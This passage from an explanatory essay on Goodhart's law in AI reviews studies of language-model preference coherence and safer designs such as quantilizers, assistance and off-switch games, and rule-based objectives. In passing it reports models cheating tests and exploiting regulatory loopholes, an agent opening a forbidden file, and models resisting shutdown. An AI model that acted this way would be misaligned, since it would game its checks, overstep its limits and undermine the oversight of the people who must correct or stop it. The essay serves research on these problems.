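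Such a person also seems vulnerable to a money pump. They could swap the London job with the £100 for the Edinburgh job, then swap that for the London job without the £100, and end up £100 worse off. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a reply by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argues that the person can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second swap.

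The reply shows that an agent can avoid certain losses without having complete preferences, but its practical effect may be smaller than it sounds. After giving up the better London offer, this person behaves as if they preferred Edinburgh to the worse London offer. An observer would have to see many different series of choices to distinguish this person from someone with complete preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical amount of computing lets an agent make choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. The agent must either approximate or satisfy the axioms by giving up even approximate success at what it originally valued. A capable agent with limited time might therefore achieve its own goals better by tolerating some inconsistency.

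Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a fully consistent agent may be undesirable. People often have no settled preference between two possible careers, for example, and an AI system that had to rank every option might steer them towards one. The researchers prefer systems that behave like tools, with consistent aims within a task but no goals beyond it, and wrote in 2024 that most existing AI systems were best thought of this way. That description still fits a theorem prover, but it is hard to apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

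An agent that seems to change its aims with every task may still have one fixed objective, so it is not necessarily a tool. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for satisfying an easy request and 2 for satisfying a hard one. If it cares about its total reward over all requests, it gains by persuading users to ask for easy things. A test of the coherence claim therefore has to compare an agent's choices across contexts, rather than only examine each context separately.

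### Preferences between imagined outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a single ranking of outcomes in language models' answers. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then repeatedly asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to choose the first.

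To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is a mean, σ² is a variance and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, the model should choose the first 76 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the answers and checked how well they predicted the rest.

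The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. Cycles among three outcomes, like the one with the clock, the lamp and the vase, occurred less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would produce them 25 per cent of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

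Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

One of their results is evidence against a consistent objective. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and found that larger models increasingly discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. A hyperbolic discounter might divide a sum by 1 plus 0.05 for each month of delay. It would then value $1,200 in 30 months at $480 and $1,000 in 24 months at about $455, so it would plan to wait for the larger sum. After 24 months, it would value the $1,200 at about $923 and take the $1,000 instead. An agent that changes its plan without learning anything new does not have one consistent objective over time.

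The main finding has held up when other researchers repeated the procedure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used it on seven newer models and four topics, including animals and public policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. A model with 9 billion parameters scored 93.6 per cent, so size seems to matter less on this test than it once did. But the paper is mainly about what it calls a "utility-behavior gap", in which consistently stated preferences fail to work as incentives. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise finds that preferences estimated from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than the preferences they state.

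Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy a test. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote six variations of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable and three with more. One set might range from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. A model that prefers the original to some other outcome should not prefer that other outcome to an improved version of the original.

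The researchers compared each of 100 of these ladders with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as every worse one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the mid-sized one, and reasoning made more difference than size. These results are direct evidence against the idea that consistency simply grows with capability, though they come from three models in one family.

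The test is also very strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. One small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. If a model's seven results were all different and in random order, it would pass about once in 5,000 comparisons, so even the smallest model was far from random. The ladders were chosen partly because another model, GPT-5.5, could put their versions in the intended order. Current models may therefore be able to tell which version is better but fail to apply that ability consistently when they compare each version with something else.

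### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. An agent with a fixed wrong goal should go wrong in the same way every time, while one without a stable goal should go wrong in different ways. They gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. One that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. A third that outputs 100 half the time and 120 the other half has a squared bias and a variance of 100 each. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance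 divided by total error (squared bias plus variance), so these models score 0, 1 and 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both groups of attempts were about equally accurate. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because hard questions take longer.

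Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but size had a mixed effect on how random those errors were. The random share fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

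Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. If bias² and variance are both 100, averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 25 and its share of the error from 50 to 20 per cent. This works for exam questions, but it cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

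Critics on the forum LessWrong dispute that inference. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that the random share of a model's error is weak evidence about its goals. A model with hardly any error could have an incoherence close to 1 and still pursue a goal very effectively, while a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The random share can also rise as models become more reliable. If a small model has a squared bias and a variance of 20 each, and a large one has 2 and 8, the random share grows from 50 to 80 per cent even though the variance falls by more than half.

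A reader's comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* adds that models keep completing longer tasks, which they could hardly do if they were losing the ability to stick to a goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments that sort questions by length of reasoning do not establish what causes the incoherence. Comparing attempts at the same question partly addresses this objection, but a model may also reason for longer because it has already become incoherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the paper's single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

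The most important limitation for Goodhart's law, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believe the training objective was not meaningfully wrong. They worry that if the objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as the other errors shrink. Their software measure cannot detect this bias because it counts how many tests the code passes, so an agent that passed every test by cheating would be recorded as having no error.

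### Whether the findings conflict

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, though they seem to reach opposite conclusions about larger models. Suppose a model chooses one outcome over another in 76 per cent of trials. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a preference for the first outcome and attribute the other 24 per cent to the spread around its utility. Hägele and colleagues would count that variation as incoherence if the first outcome were the correct answer. A model can have a stable average ranking and still act unpredictably in any one trial.

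*Utility Engineering* and *Incoherent Values?* reach conflicting answers on whether stated preferences become more consistent with scale. The second study uses a stricter test, because the ranking has to extend to new variations, which is closer to what having an objective means. Its finding that reasoning helps is compatible with the Hot Mess results. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, and when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, incoherence also fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Incoherence rose when attempts happened to run longer.

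None of these experiments shows that models are converging on one objective that governs what they do in every situation, or that they lack goals. To complete a software task that takes a person many hours, an agent must keep to an aim long enough to finish, even if it adopts a different aim the next day. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the Hot Mess study, had earlier suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By that rule, a model with ten times the capability and half the coherence is five times as effective.

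The delegation claim requires no more consistency than that. An agent can exploit a test without having any goal that outlasts it, so weak coherence across tasks offers little protection against proxy failure within a single task. Weak coherence would be a stronger reason to doubt that a system will pursue a hidden aim for months, through many unrelated jobs.

Researchers could learn more by rerunning real episodes of misbehaviour. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file anyway. Researchers could not tell from one run whether it had a fixed wrong goal or had failed to act on its own judgement. A stable preference for passing the checks would be the better explanation if it opened the file in nearly every repetition and made similar choices in unrelated tasks. If it opened the file only occasionally, the lapse would look more like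 an accident.

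## Designs that do not maximise a fixed objective

Most results suggesting that proxies are dangerous concern an agent that maximises a fixed proxy. If people can build useful agents that work differently, those results apply to one design, not to engineered rationality in general. An agent could search less hard, treat its objective as uncertain, let people revise the objective, or follow standards for how it acts. Each approach relies on something designers may not have and gives up some of a maximiser's usefulness.

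### Choosing at random from the good options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, a set of actions that people trust, each with a probability. For a trading program, these could be the plans a human trader might make, weighted by how likely a trader is to make them. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility under its proxy, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the trader. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that considers only plans a trader might make.

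MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's main result, that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. To see why, let γ(a) be the base probability of an action a, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have base probabilities that add up to q, so it divides them by q to make them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

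Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

Suppose one human trading plan in a million would crash the market and cost £1 billion, and the rest are harmless. The expected harm of imitating the trader is £1,000. If q is 0.01 and the harmful plan scores in the top 1% on the proxy, the quantilizer picks it with a probability of one in 10,000, so the expected harm is £100,000. A maximiser would be certain to pick the plan if it had the highest score, causing £1 billion of harm. With this q, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the trader's, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score on the proxy.

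The cap applies equally to good plans. If one human plan in a million is brilliant and safe, a 0.01-quantilizer will find it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The guarantee also gives no useful protection when ordinary behaviour is risky. If 1 per cent of human plans end in disaster, a hundredfold increase allows disaster every time.

MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. If a 0.01-quantilizer chooses afresh each day, a particular pair of actions on two days can become 10,000 times as likely as before, and a particular sequence over ten days 10²⁰ times as likely. The total harm stays within the hundredfold limit if it is just the sum of each day's harm, but can exceed it if the harm comes from the combination of actions, as when ten innocent-looking trades together corner a market. Applying the method once to whole ten-day plans restores the limit, but the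 program then has to commit to a plan in advance.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the bound as a guarantee about performance. If the proxy never undervalues an action, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q, where k is the average harm in human demonstrations that the proxy fails to count.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest uncounted harm | Guaranteed performance |
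|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 10 | −7.3 |

A designer who knew k could choose a good q, but k measures what the proxy leaves out. If the proxy can also undervalue actions, Carey proves that either imitation or maximisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but the only quantilizer that clearly beat imitation was the one with q at 0.01 on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. This may be partly because Carey had too little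 data. There were 3,835 demonstrations of hopping but only 380 of pinball, and the best 1 per cent of 380 is fewer than four games.

Best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, has a similar bound on expected harm. An answer is at most n times as likely to be selected as to appear in a single draw, so expected harm is at most n times that of a single draw. Quality can still fall, as it did in the hiring example with heavy-tailed errors.

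Two recent studies propose ways to prevent that fall in language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rise and then a fall in true reward is inevitable for a broad class of inference-time methods. The hiring example with normal errors showed no fall, so the claim must also depend on the kind of errors the proxy makes. The study proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the best amount of selection, and reports that it reduces reward hacking with little extra computation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that assigns a low value to options the agent has little evidence about. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy under the cautious version kept improving. The researchers needed the problems' known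 answers to see whether caution was helping, and a developer may not have an answer key.

Neither study built a quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build. A reply to readers in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says it is an open problem how to train one.

### Aiming for a target

Simon's satisficer stops searching and takes the first option it finds that is good enough. But this standard sets no upper limit, so building a maximiser that earns £5 billion would satisfy a program that must earn at least £5,000. MIRI discusses this objection. A quantilizer that samples from the actions of human traders avoids the problem if those traders almost never build maximisers.

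Aspiration-based designs avoid maximisation by giving the agent a range for its expected result, such as £4,000 to £6,000, with an upper limit as well as a lower one. If one plan should earn £2,000 and another £8,000, the agent can toss a coin between them or look for a single plan that should earn about £5,000. Many plans will usually qualify, so the agent chooses between them by separate safety criteria, such as using few resources or doing nothing irreversible. Supporters of these designs prefer explicit criteria to a quantilizer's random choice.

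A modest target does not rule out conflict, however. An agent designed to make only a certain number of paperclips will miss its target if somebody switches it off, so it may still have a reason to resist. The safety criteria are also proxies. If the agent always picks the plan that uses the fewest resources, it is maximising again, and it may exploit whatever the measure of resources leaves out. Nobody appears to have published a test of either a quantilizer or an aspiration-based agent built from a current language model.

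### An assistant that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes changing what the agent believes about its objective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the resulting assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows.

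*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to show when a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so booking without asking is better than doing nothing. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 ×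 30, or 18.

The general proof assumes that Alice approves the booking exactly when its value to her, U, is positive. Asking then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never less than the U from booking or the 0 from doing nothing. So on average, asking is at least as good as the better of those two options, and it is strictly better whenever Rob thinks U could be either positive or negative.

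The advantage of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Rob mishears Alice's "yes" as "no", or her "no" as "yes", with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking if e is above about 1.2 per cent. With the wider range of −40 to 60, Rob should ask unless e is above about 31 per cent. The same reasoning applies if Alice makes mistakes about what is good for her. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

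An assistant that learns well becomes more confident about Alice's preferences, so it has less reason to ask her. That is fine if it has learned the right preferences, but if it has misunderstood how her behaviour reflects them, it can become confident in the wrong ones and treat her objections as mistakes.

Neth adds a more basic reason why a machine might not ask. The case for asking resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead it. Correct updating can also require an impractical amount of computation, so a machine that understands its own limits should allow for mistakes. Neth notes that even a small chance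 of faulty updating means the agent should refuse information in some situations. Asking is therefore not guaranteed to be the right choice every time, but this does not show that the exceptions are common. A machine that usually benefits from asking could still be much safer than one that never does.

Asking can also cause a harmful delay. In the example where asking gains Rob 0.5, it is a mistake if the delay lowers Alice's payoff by 1. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber et al. (2025) find that when a person and a machine each have private information, letting them communicate a limited amount can make the machine defer less, even when both play optimally.

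The assistance game keeps expected-utility maximisation but changes what the agent maximises. This is evidence that a fully rational agent need not pursue a fixed proxy. But somebody still has to specify which preferences the agent considers and how they show up in human behaviour. If the true preferences are not among those considered, more observation won't reveal them. An error in either specification could do the same damage as an error in a proxy.

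Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built the first assistant of this kind for a large problem. It helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The assistant and the builder share a reward of one point for each block they correctly place or remove and minus one for each incorrect change. While choosing its actions, the assistant predicts what the builder will do next and what the reward will be.

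Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated builder. Alone, the builder completed 71 per cent of a house in about 200 actions; with the assistant, the pair completed 80 per cent and the builder needed 158 actions. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method was almost no help, because it learned early in training that most of its changes were wrong and so did very little. Human players also needed fewer actions with the new assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it removed the others at that height.

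This work shows that a machine can act usefully while unsure of its goal, but it avoids the hardest part of the problem. Every goal was an arrangement of blocks, so the assistant always considered the right kind of objective, and the researchers could calculate the true reward exactly during training. The assistant was not a language model, and Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how developers might train language models this way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that existing methods work well in experiments, but that learning to play these games with provable optimality has remained an open problem. In general, even computing the best pair of strategies is intractable.

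### Knowing only that proxies fail

In *All I know is Goodhart*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asks how much an agent could gain from knowing only that Goodhart's law applies to its proxy. He writes the true objective as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the unknown difference. If every W is as likely as its opposite, −W, they cancel out on average, and the agent maximises V as if it were the true objective.

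People who invoke Goodhart's law usually mean that maximising the proxy does harm. Armstrong expresses this as the condition that the policy that maximises the proxy, V, has a lower true value than some default policy, such as doing nothing. This condition rules out many possible differences between V and the true value but few of their opposites, so the remaining differences no longer cancel out, and the agent no longer simply maximises V.

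Suppose an agent has three options: doing nothing, which has a proxy score of 0, a moderate plan that scores 5, and an extreme plan that scores 10. The true value of the moderate plan is either 2 above or 2 below its score, and that of the extreme plan is either 20 above or 20 below, with equal probability. Without further information, the agent chooses the extreme plan because its expected true value is 10. If the agent knows that the highest-scoring plan is worse than doing nothing, then the extreme plan's true value must be −10, so the agent chooses the moderate plan.

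A reader of Armstrong's essay points out that a capable agent will get around this condition by choosing an extreme plan it does not cover, such as one that scores 9 and whose error is unrelated to the first plan's. Designers could add that every plan with a very high proxy score is bad, but the reader notes that this may be only a complicated way to describe a satisficer. Another reader asks how an agent that knows only the proxy could have sensible beliefs about the proxy's error. The Bayesian correction for noisy scores has the same weakness. Armstrong does not claim that the condition alone is enough, and proposes adding more of what people know about their values. His argument shows that an agent can benefit from knowing its proxy is flawed, but only if it also knows something about where the flaws are.

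### Changing the proxy or stopping

People can also keep the maximiser but update its proxy as the world changes. Neth discusses a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about this design. At each moment, the proxy covers the features on which extra resources would add the most and the least true utility, and every other feature stays fixed. For example, a university department would reward whatever it currently neglects most and take the time from whatever it overdoes. If the Compactness condition holds, this process leads to the best feasible state. But the designers would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and Neth says people use proxies because they can't do this.

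Neth also considers a less demanding method, which he calls "chill optimization". People maximise the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a robot starts at (3, 3). Someone who could not measure beauty, but noticed when true utility began to fall, would stop the robot close to the best possible result. Karwowski and colleagues' rule for early stopping is similar, but it requires an estimate of how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

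Even the direction of change can be hard to see. The decline in the German forests took decades to become obvious. Other events can hide the effect of a target, as the recession and the strong pound did in Britain in the early 1980s. People might stop a good policy because of a natural disaster, or continue a bad one because something else was improving. Neth adds that governments and companies may have legal or institutional reasons to continue after they notice the damage.

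People must also be able to stop an AI system. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks making a system accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world. That seems reasonable, since the designers then need to get only one kind of behaviour right. But the method does not protect against harm that is already irreversible when people notice it.

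In Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiment with written regulations, revising the rules to close known loopholes did not make them safe to maximise, because the language model found others. The fall in cheating from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more encouraging. If a change in training caused it, revision between versions can help considerably, provided developers can detect the problem and withdraw the old model.

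### Judging actions instead of outcomes

A different approach rewards an agent for acting well, whatever the result. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives deontological, after the branch of ethics that judges actions by duties and rules. Their example is imitation. An agent rewarded for imitating people has no reason to seek a high score through strange actions, because those actions would not match what people did.

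Carey proves a result that supports this approach. Suppose designers cannot bound how far the proxy overvalues or undervalues an action, and know only that the uncounted harm in human demonstrations averages at most k. Imitation still guarantees the demonstrations' average proxy score minus k. For every other strategy, some hidden objective consistent with the demonstrations makes its performance arbitrarily bad. However, this result applies to a perfect imitator. A trained one only approximates what people do, and its mistakes can lead it into situations nobody demonstrated.

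However, a system trained by imitation may never do much better than the people it copies. Designers could reward a system for finding a cure for cancer without knowing one themselves, but nobody could demonstrate the cure for it to imitate. In the Minecraft study, the people who built houses found an assistant trained by imitation considerably less helpful than Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant, which could work out its own way to complement the builder. A system that has learned from thousands of doctors could still know more than any one of them, work faster and avoid some of their individual lapses, but it would struggle to find a treatment that required a method none of them had used.

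Rules leave an agent more freedom than imitation does. "Do not open another candidate's files" excludes one kind of action and leaves the agent to decide how to do everything else. But if the agent is also maximising an outcome, it has a reason to look for actions that achieve the same result as the forbidden one without technically breaking the rule. Designers who add enough rules to prevent this may get something like the work-to-rule strike that Scott describes. Somebody also has to interpret each rule in new cases, as Chapman argues about formal methods in general.

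A written constitution, a document of principles for how an AI system should behave, leaves some of these decisions to the system's own judgement. Whether it counts as a way of judging conduct depends on how developers use it. Marklund and colleagues mention a constitution as one possible source of a reward function over outcomes. If developers score each result for how well it fits the document and train the system to raise that score, the score becomes a proxy, and the system may learn to look principled to the grader. A system could instead use the document as a guide when it chooses each action, with no score to maximise. This would depend on the system having learned to understand the principles and care about following them, and developers would have to use some imperfect measure to train for that too.

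Rules of conduct can work very well or hardly at all on current models. In Phan and colleagues' 2026 tests, the instruction "Don't cheat!" almost stopped GPT-6 Astra from cheating but made much less difference to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both agents still had a task to complete and a checker to satisfy, which could conflict with following the rule. The results are therefore better evidence about adding rules to an agent that pursues outcomes than about an agent that people train and judge only on its conduct.
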